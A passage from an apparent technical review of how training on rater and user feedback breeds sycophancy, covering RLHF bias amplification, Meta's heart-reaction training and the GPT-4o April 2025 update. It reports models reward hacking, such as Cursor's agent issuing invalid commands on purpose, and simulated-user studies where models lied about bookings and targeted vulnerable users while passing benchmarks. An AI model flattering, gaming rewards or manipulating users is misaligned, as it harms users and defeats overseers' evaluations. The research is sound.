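The theorem covers only this one step. If the developers then take the new model as their starting model, collect fresh comparisons, find the same 55–45 split and train again at the same strength, the odds grow 2.73-fold each time, so agreement reaches 76% and then 90%. Repeating the step adds the assumptions that the raters' bias stays the same and that each round's penalty is measured from the latest model, so no penalty keeps the model close to the original. Three such steps are equivalent to a single step at strength 15.

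The example also assumes that every answer either agrees or corrects, that the two kinds differ in reward only by this gap, that the reward model learns the gap exactly, and that training finds the ideal policy. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism rather than predict a particular model's behaviour.

The result depends heavily on the starting model and on which way the raters lean:

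| Agreement at the start | Raters choose agreement | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| 1% | 55% | 2.7% | 7% | 17% |
| 30% | 45% | 14% | 5% | 2% |

A confident starting model changes little in one step, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues write that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only for a single step. The odds in the second row still grow 2.73-fold with each step, so two more steps would take agreement from 17% to 60%. Only a model that never agrees would avoid this growth over repeated steps. Confidence also slows improvement. A model that agrees 99% of the time would still agree 97% of the time after one step with raters who favour corrections 55 to 45.

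In the last row, the raters lean towards the truth, and the same mechanism makes the model more accurate than they are. But they have to lean towards the truth on each kind of request. Suppose they favour agreement 55 to 45 on 35% of requests and correction by the same margin on the rest. After three steps, the model agrees 90% of the time on the first kind of request and 2% on the second. Average agreement barely shows this change, moving from 30% to 28% after one step and 33% after three.

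### When raters' bias produces a reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can tell the reward model which of the two kinds to score higher. Shapira and colleagues summarise raters' bias on these mixed pairs as

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right],$$

where $P$ is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer, and the average covers all mixed pairs the starting model could produce. If a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap equals $B$.

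$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is −0.09, because the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Very weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. At strength 5, however, training drops the absurd answers and favours the plausible ones, and agreement rises from 30% to 75%. A negative $B$ therefore does not rule out a large rise in agreement under strong optimisation.

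Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the paper gives a four-answer example where $B$ is positive but the fitted reward gap is negative. A large enough $B$ rules this out. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed comparisons, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the gap is positive whenever $B$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the 55–45 bias is large enough if the average error is below 1.8 percentage points.

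Collecting requests from both sides of a debate doesn't remove the bias, since raters may favour whichever view the user expresses. They may find a supportive answer kinder, or share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes cause much of the bias, it should be strongest when people rate answers to their own requests, as PRISM participants did. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but didn't test it.

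### What public reward models favour

To see how often a gap occurs, the same team took factual questions and added either a user's tentative guess or a user's challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that aimed to correct it. They scored the answers with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the challenges.

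They next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour under best-of-$N$ selection. In this method, a model writes $N$ answers and the system shows the one with the highest reward. If $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, agreement changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,\,U^{N-1})$. The change depends only on how the reward ranks the answers, so if every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correction, a model that agreed 30% of the time would agree 76% of the time with best-of-four.

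As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The model also agreed more often after it was trained with reinforcement learning.

The team measured the gaps on one model's answers and ran the selection on another's, so the gaps seem to carry over between models. But the team used the same reward model for both steps, which makes a match in direction less surprising. The reinforcement-learning result comes from a single pair of models. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect tone or length. Some prompts don't contain a false belief, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

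### Whether repeated training compounds or corrects

The worked example assumed that each round adds to the last. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small language models. In each round, the latest model answered 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model chose between the answers in place of human raters. The team then trained a fresh small reward model on those choices and used it to train the policy.

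Over the rounds, the small reward model's scores moved closer to the labeller's and the policy improved, but the gains shrank after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. The most reliable method was to keep the comparisons from every round and restart from the original model each time. When training instead continued from the latest model, the policy never recovered from early over-optimisation, and its average score from the labeller was zero or below in the last two rounds.

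Fresh labels helped because the labeller was right by definition, so every disagreement was the small reward model's mistake. Fresh labels can't correct a bias in the labeller. If human raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, each new batch of labels will contain the same bias, and a better reward model will only learn it more precisely. Restarting would still limit the damage. In the worked example, agreement would return to 54% every round instead of climbing to 90%.

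Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, analyse a slower loop. In each round, the model offers $K$ candidates, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the winners. With two candidates and the 55–45 bias, each round moves agreement from $p$ to $p + 0.1\,p(1-p)$, so it rises from 30% to 32% in the first round and reaches 90% after about 30 rounds. They prove that without outside data, the loop converges to producing only the answers with the greatest average appeal among those the first model could produce. When two kinds of answer are almost tied, a tiny change in reward determines which one takes over completely.

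Mixing data from a fixed source into every round prevents this. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop settles at a single stable point if the fixed data make up more than $(K-1)/K$ of the total, which is half for two candidates and three quarters for four. If 60% of the data came from the original model, agreement in the example would settle at about 31%. It is not yet known whether smaller shares also guarantee stability when people choose among a finite number of candidates.

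### How online training narrows what a model represents

A loop like this can remove variety even when nobody is wrong. If 55 people in 100 prefer detailed answers and 45 prefer brief ones, the same arithmetic leads to a model that writes only detailed answers. As brief answers become rare, fewer comparisons include them, so the system has less chance to learn who prefers them.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, looked for such narrowing in online preference learning, where the model writes new answers between rounds of training. They began with DPO on 10,000 comparisons and ran four further rounds with 5,000 new requests each. They tested one standard method in which a separate reward model chose between the answers, and another in which the model being trained chose between its own answers. GPT-4o then labelled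 the qualities each answer seemed to emphasise, using fixed lists for style, tone, harmlessness, informativeness and the reader's assumed knowledge.

Under both methods, the mix of qualities moved away from the initial model's. The average answer grew from 1,409 characters to 1,709 with the separate reward model and to 2,412 with self-judging. Both methods also made the models less accurate at identifying which of two answers human labellers had marked as more honest or more harmless.

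The proposed remedy uses a classifier to assign desired qualities to each new request, then adjusts their overall proportions to match the original comparisons. GPT-4o turns these qualities into written instructions that the model receives before it answers. Without this adjustment, the classifier exaggerates the majority taste. Depth was the main informativeness quality in 65% of the original comparisons, but the classifier assigned it to 82% of new requests. With the full method, accuracy on the human-labelled pairs rose from 47% to 73% for harmlessness and from 63% to 81% for honesty. Answers averaged 1,187 characters.

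Only automated judges rated the new answers during the four rounds, so the drift may differ with fresh human feedback. The remedy also protects only the qualities on Kim and colleagues' lists, and it keeps them in the same proportions as the original data. If those data over-represent one group's taste, the remedy preserves the imbalance.

### A penalty for agreement, and what it needs to know

Developers who know which behaviour they want to contain can act on it directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, where

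$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

The resulting policy is provably the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. In the worked example, the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.20, which cancels the reward gap and holds agreement at 30%. When feedback already favours correction, $\lambda$ is zero and training is unchanged. The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the starting model already had.

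To apply the penalty, the developer must know which requests contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Identifying false beliefs is difficult because it requires knowing the truth about everything users ask. Penalising agreement with true beliefs would teach the model to contradict people who are right. Calculating $\lambda$ separately for every request would also take a lot of computation, so the team suggests a single value for all of them. That only stops average agreement from rising, so agreement can still increase on some requests if it decreases on others.

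Options for the second requirement include asking a language model to judge agreement, training a small classifier, or reading agreement from the model's internal activations. All of them will make mistakes, because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief by leaving something out. A model trained against such a detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues point to earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection, but they haven't tested their own penalty in a full training run.

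### Bias from the state raters are in

An agreement penalty does nothing about biases that nobody has thought to look for. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that one such bias may come from raters' working conditions. Someone who spends weeks reading about abuse and self-harm, under pressure and with little support, might start to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort and postpone practical advice. The same person might choose differently under better working conditions.

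In their illustrative example, 20% of comparisons come from raters in this state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Across all comparisons, this raises the comforting answer's share from 50% to 53% and adds about 0.12 to the reward gap in its favour. With training at strength 5, that multiplies the odds of the model giving the comforting answer by about 1.8.

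Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't average out the bias, because it always shifts their choices the same way. Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their choices have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Comparing raters with one another would miss a bias they all share, and so would testing the reward model on more choices by the same people.

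There is no direct evidence yet that this happens. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it isn't known how often those workers also compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose an audit with 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline crisis messages. Auditors would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure how early and how strongly the model comforts the user, and how much practical help it offers. If training favours warmth in general, comfort should increase across all topics. Under their hypothesis, it should increase mainly where the user is distressed.

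That pattern alone would not show that the raters' state caused it, because a company might have designed its chatbot to respond this way. The planned pilot, on three successive versions of one open model, would test only whether the measurements work. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to disturbing material. Testing this requires records that link each choice to the rater's recent work, or an experiment that varies the working conditions. Such an experiment would need ethical review because it could harm the raters.

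## Using users' reactions as the training reward

Much of the feedback discussed so far came from people recruited to judge answers. A chatbot's ordinary users also judge its answers when they press a thumbs-up, add an emoji or carry on talking. Developers can use these reactions as the training reward.

Users' reactions are attractive as a training reward partly because a popular chatbot collects them from millions of people for free, whereas annotators must be paid. The reactions may also be more relevant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators who follow a company's guidelines reveal what its researchers value, which may not be what users want. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that companies have a commercial motive, since people who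 like the answers tend to use the product more.

A paid annotator usually compares two answers to the same request, whereas Ana sees only one and rarely reacts to it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) lists two difficulties already known from click data: silence does not necessarily mean dislike, and the reactions come from an unrepresentative selection of cases.

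A reward model can learn from single answers nearly as well as from pairs. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons. But the labels came from people who had compared two answers, so the test doesn't show how much silence and selection distort real reactions.

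A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, but a user's messages can reveal their mood, opinions and perhaps weaknesses. Training on users' reactions can therefore teach the model tactics that work on people with those traits.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, on users' heart reactions. Users leave a heart by holding a finger on a message and picking the emoji, and they do this for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

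1. The team chose a signal. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that answers which earn hearts make people stay.
2. They trained a reward model on a million messages, of which 100,000 had hearts. It read up to ten turns of conversation and predicted whether the last answer would get one. On later conversations, a message with a heart outscored one without about 85% of the time.
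3. They checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that the version had produced in live tests. None of these versions had trained directly on hearts, so the check could not show whether the score would stay reliable under that pressure.
4. They trained the chatbot, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, on three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which gave three versions.
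5. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and the true interval is probably wider because the calculation treats all prompts as independent, although one person may send many.

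The answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight on hearts and 16% at the higher one. If the scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, where only differences between scores matter, the larger drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer an average answer from the version without hearts to one from the higher-weight version about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to one from the lower-weight version about 52% of the time. In both versions with hearts, the share of unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose from 11.4% to just under 13%.

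### More goodbyes and fewer questions

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Users may have been thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the last message.

The trained chatbot therefore said goodbye more often, sometimes absurdly. It answered one greeting by saying the chat had been nice and wishing the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on heart reactions said goodbye repeatedly.

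Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. Their share of answers rose by about two percentage points, and each drew hearts at twice the average rate. If that rate held, they would add about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The goodbyes are useful mainly as a visible sign of a problem, since a chatbot obviously shouldn't say "bye" to someone who has just said hello.

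Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many questions at the end of their answers. Some of the missing questions were probably no loss, because "How can I help you further?" is often filler. But a question can also elicit preferences. Suppose Ana asks for a cover letter. A chatbot that asks which job she wants will write a better letter, and the log will contain a preference she stated herself. A chatbot that writes a generic letter without asking has to guess, and the log may never show that the guess was wrong. Training on reactions can therefore reduce the preference data available for the next round of training. The Meta experiment counted the missing questions but did not measure what users would have revealed in reply.

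As a remedy, Han and colleagues suggest pursuing hearts only among answers with a high helpfulness score, though they left this for later work. When training adds rewards together, a large enough gain in hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, provided the helpfulness model scores unnecessary goodbyes as unhelpful.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

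OpenAI used a similar reward to train an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding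 sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and the rest on the thumbs signal, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With 60% on the main signal, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Changing only the weights reverses which answer training favours, and Shapira and colleagues' theorem implies that even a small lead can produce a large change in behaviour.

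Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect, which fits the uneven results Jain and colleagues got with memory profiles. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not report comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

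Before release, OpenAI tested the update offline by running it on prepared prompts in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, and the results looked good. None of the tests used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. The company also ran a live A/B test with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new model. According to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, people preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

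OpenAI should have given this result less weight. The live test measured whether users approved, and the new reward had trained the model to win their approval, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well on both. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

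OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

### What developers have done since

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI announced that it had changed how it used feedback, without giving details, and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product. But people also came back to HH, a flattering model, so a high return rate doesn't by itself show that a model is useful.

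OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more specific remedy, which was to score answers for sycophancy and use the score as a training reward. On prepared prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If the same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the test results, some of the improvement may be limited to forms of sycophancy that the grader detects. OpenAI still used users' reactions, together with measurements of whether answers were correct, to train GPT-5's router, the component that selects which model answers a request.

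Fortune reported that some users protested when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Earlier protests had already saved GPT-4o once, but by the time of the 2026 protests only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it on a given day. A company that let its most vocal users decide would have kept the agreeable model, though those users may also have been attached to it for reasons other than flattery.

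Meta has published the clearest later statement about training on reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several kinds of user reaction and found them "unsuitable for direct optimization" with reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. The prediction therefore favours long answers over questions.
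- Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the prediction favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the answer.
- A user who was already happy may reward a poor answer, because the reaction partly reflects earlier turns.

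The team used trained annotators' preferences as its main reward. It used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate answers when building training examples. This limits how far training can exploit flaws in the predictions, since the ranking can only choose among answers that existing models already write.

Nie and colleagues had made the reward harder to exploit, but they were still aiming for engagement. Annotators judged which answers were more engaging, and week-long live tests measured how regularly and how much people used each new version. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased both measures, regularity by up to 8.8% and amount by up to 19.4%.

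The exception was version 12. On conversations from the live product, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than for any successful version. On internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. Usage fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the model had overfitted the reward, and has since aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning. One failure is little evidence for an exact limit, but the gap between the two kinds of conversation was also a useful sign of overfitting.

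Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, updated its model from users' reactions faster than Meta or OpenAI did. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training a coding agent on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

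Unlike Meta's chatbot, which had learned to ask too few questions, Cursor's agent learned to ask too many. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking for clarification. It would have made fewer and fewer edits if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. The team had also been discarding data from cases where the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The team solved this by counting those cases as failures.

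Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people with work to do won't put up with a model that cheats. This is plausible for code, where a user soon discovers that a program doesn't run, but much less so for relationship advice or conversations about conspiracy theories, where the user may enjoy a wrong answer and never discover the error.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

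Williams and colleagues tested how far such training could push a model toward harmful answers if some users approved of them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users in four settings. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model to make answers with positive feedback more likely and answers with negative feedback less likely, then repeated the process with the new model.

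| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip, with a faulty booking tool | Apparent success | To claim that it had booked the trip, or to talk the user out of going |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
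| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in most of these settings. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drugs wants encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful support. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. In one example, it treated two users differently even though their descriptions were almost identical apart from their character traits.

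A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouraging a harmful wish gains the model one point of reward from a vulnerable user and loses it one point with anybody else. Encouraging everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user, so training would discourage it. But if the model can recognise vulnerable users, it gains reward by encouraging only them. Even an unreliable cue would increase its reward, as long as the cue picks out all the vulnerable users and wrongly picks out fewer than about 2% of the others. The incentive doesn't depend on the size of the group, although a smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from and requires a more reliable cue.

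Average scores hide this behaviour. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the model gave all of them harmful advice, 98% of its conversations would still look fine. The model trained with this mix of users scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. These tests use their own prompts, which may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Two countermeasures gave mixed results. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, the model still encouraged harmful wishes in the therapy setting. Its scores on the public tests improved, however, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

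Having another language model veto harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but no version of the veto worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead found reasons for the user to reconsider the trip, which the veto was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

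Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked the model to write out its thoughts before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### How far the simulations apply to real people

The experiments show what training does with a certain kind of feedback, but not how many people give it, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users approve of harm. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic, since trying the harmful activity always went well for the user. The vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible, which made them easier to identify, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Attempts with up to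 ten turns made training unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm.

A direct test would require repeatedly training a model on real people's approval of potentially harmful advice, which Williams and colleagues note would be expensive and ethically difficult. Later studies have tested parts of the process instead.

Users sometimes approve of answers that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude might distort the user's picture of reality or take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had made a judgement or taken an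 action that didn't fit their values, probably because the signs of this often included regret.

These ratings suggest that people penalise harm once they notice it, and may reward it until then. However, users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

The same study tested whether a standard reward model has this bias. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the researchers used the reward model to select from up to 32 answers by Claude. Selecting answers this way didn't reduce the share that were disempowering, nor did it increase it much. This reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so we can't infer from the result what would happen with one trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

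How well users' reactions work as a reward depends partly on whether people notice when a chatbot steers them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden aim. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. For someone who would otherwise choose it 20% of the time, that means choosing it 56% to 67% of the time. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so their approval would have been a poor way to detect the hidden aim. The experiment doesn't show that training on approval would produce such an aim, because the researchers had given it to the advisers.

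Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Those evaluators were recruited, and the tasks were less harmful. Evidence from real people therefore supports several steps in the argument, but no published experiment covered here has trained a model on real users' reactions and shown that it learns to target vulnerable users.

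### Checks for a system trained on reactions

The easiest check is to compare, before training, answers that received a reaction with similar ones that did not, looking at their wording, length and place in the conversation. A simple word count would have shown that goodbyes drew twice as many hearts. Nie and colleagues make such comparisons throughout training, for features such as emojis and stock phrases. They also found that correcting the reward is not always enough. When they hid emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer, because it was copying the style of earlier messages. They now also clean up the conversation histories used in training.

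Developers also need to know who supplies the feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary accounts can make a model give false information to all its users. Limiting each account's influence would make this harder, though a group of accounts could still act together.

It makes sense to start training with a low weight on reactions and raise it in steps, as Han and colleagues did, while tracking measures that the reward does not include. For a coding agent, one such measure is whether the program works a week later. For advice, developers could ask a sample of users later whether it helped, and have experts assess the answers without seeing the users' ratings. Delayed surveys can also mislead, since someone who has adopted a false belief may still be grateful for it. Using long-term satisfaction as a reward may also strengthen the incentive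 to influence people over time.

Developers should chart the number of questions a model asks separately, because a sudden fall may mean that the model is skipping questions users don't reward, and a sudden rise may mean that it is avoiding work. A better reward would give a clarifying question some credit for the answer it makes possible. Developers should also keep failed and abandoned conversations in the data, or the model may learn to produce whichever kind of conversation they discard.

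Before release, someone with the authority to stop it has to test the model for behaviour that users might like but the developer doesn't want. Average scores are not enough, so developers can take prompts like those in the training data, write pairs that differ only in signs of the user's vulnerability, and compare the model's answers. It is also better to search deliberately for conversations with at-risk users than to rely on random samples. If 2% of users are at risk, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and even a larger sample may contain too few to show a pattern.

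A gradual release limits the damage from problems these tests miss, as long as the previous version is ready to be restored. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows faster repairs but leaves less time to notice a harm before the next version learns from it.

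## Finding out whether the system has changed its users

The corrections for exposure and position assumed that Ana's tastes never change, so she likes 60% of politics stories and 70% of science stories however many she reads. If reading about politics makes her like politics more, no reweighting of the news app's log can recover a single true rate, because the rate depends on what the app has shown her. The app's estimate may be correct today only because an earlier mistake by the app changed her tastes.

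### Models in which exposure changes taste

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues simulate a simple rule in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). A person has an interest score $\mu$ for each topic and taps on a story on that topic with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. Tapping raises the score by a fixed step $\delta$, and skipping the story lowers it by the same step.

Ana's 60% liking for politics corresponds to a score of about 0.4. If $\delta$ is 0.1, each politics story raises her score by 0.02 on average, because she taps 60% of the time and passes 40%. Once she likes 90% of politics stories, the average rise is 0.08. A topic she likes 30% of the time loses 0.04 per story on average. High interests therefore tend to climb and low ones to sink, both at an increasing rate. If the app shows politics forever, her chance of tapping approaches either 1 or 0. Early luck affects which,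 and there is about a one in ten chance that it approaches 0 even though she starts out liking politics.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In the weak form, the interest may keep returning in between. The main requirement is that a high interest always has some chance of rising further and a low one some chance of falling further. Even a reader whose interest always tends back to normal meets this condition, because a long enough run of taps will eventually happen, though it may take far more than a lifetime. The strong form, in which the interest leaves and never returns, matters more in practice. It also requires that steps are limited in size and that the average outward push at both extremes never falls below some fixed amount.

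The recommender affects how fast users' interests become extreme. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, a system given the user's exact current interests drove them to extremes faster than one that estimated them by Thompson sampling, because it kept showing items that already drew taps. The process was slowest with random recommendations, but it still happened. Exploration can speed it up by finding the items with the strongest pull. The only general safeguard in this model is to limit how many times each item is shown, which requires a steady supply of new items. A news app has new stories every day, but if Ana's interest is in politics as a topic, a new politics story doesn't count as a new item.

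That model treats items as unrelated. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study matrix factorisation, where a reaction to one item changes the scores of similar ones. If the system gives an item the score $s$, it predicts that the user will like it with probability $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The true probability is

$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\, r(s), \qquad r(s)\approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2},$$

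where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user is influenced, and $\alpha$ is the smaller of $\sigma(s)$ and $1-\sigma(s)$, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, a story the app expects Ana to like 60% of the time is one she actually likes 76% of the time. The app raises its score, and her liking moves ahead again. The drift is largest for mild preferences and nearly vanishes for firm ones. At a predicted 88%, it adds only half a percentage point.

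Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary enough, the system and the user can be in equilibrium only when the estimated preferences are all zero. They also prove that even the slightest preference ends this equilibrium, after which the estimated preferences grow in every round. But the formula partly assumes this result, since it makes the user more enthusiastic than the system predicts about everything the system scores above zero. The proof also doesn't show how fast the estimates grow, and because the drift fades so quickly, the final approach to certainty could be very slow.

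Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a taste as a direction. The person's preferences $p$ and each item $q$ are lists of numbers scaled to length 1, and their inner product is how much the person likes the item. After each recommendation the preferences become

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t,$$

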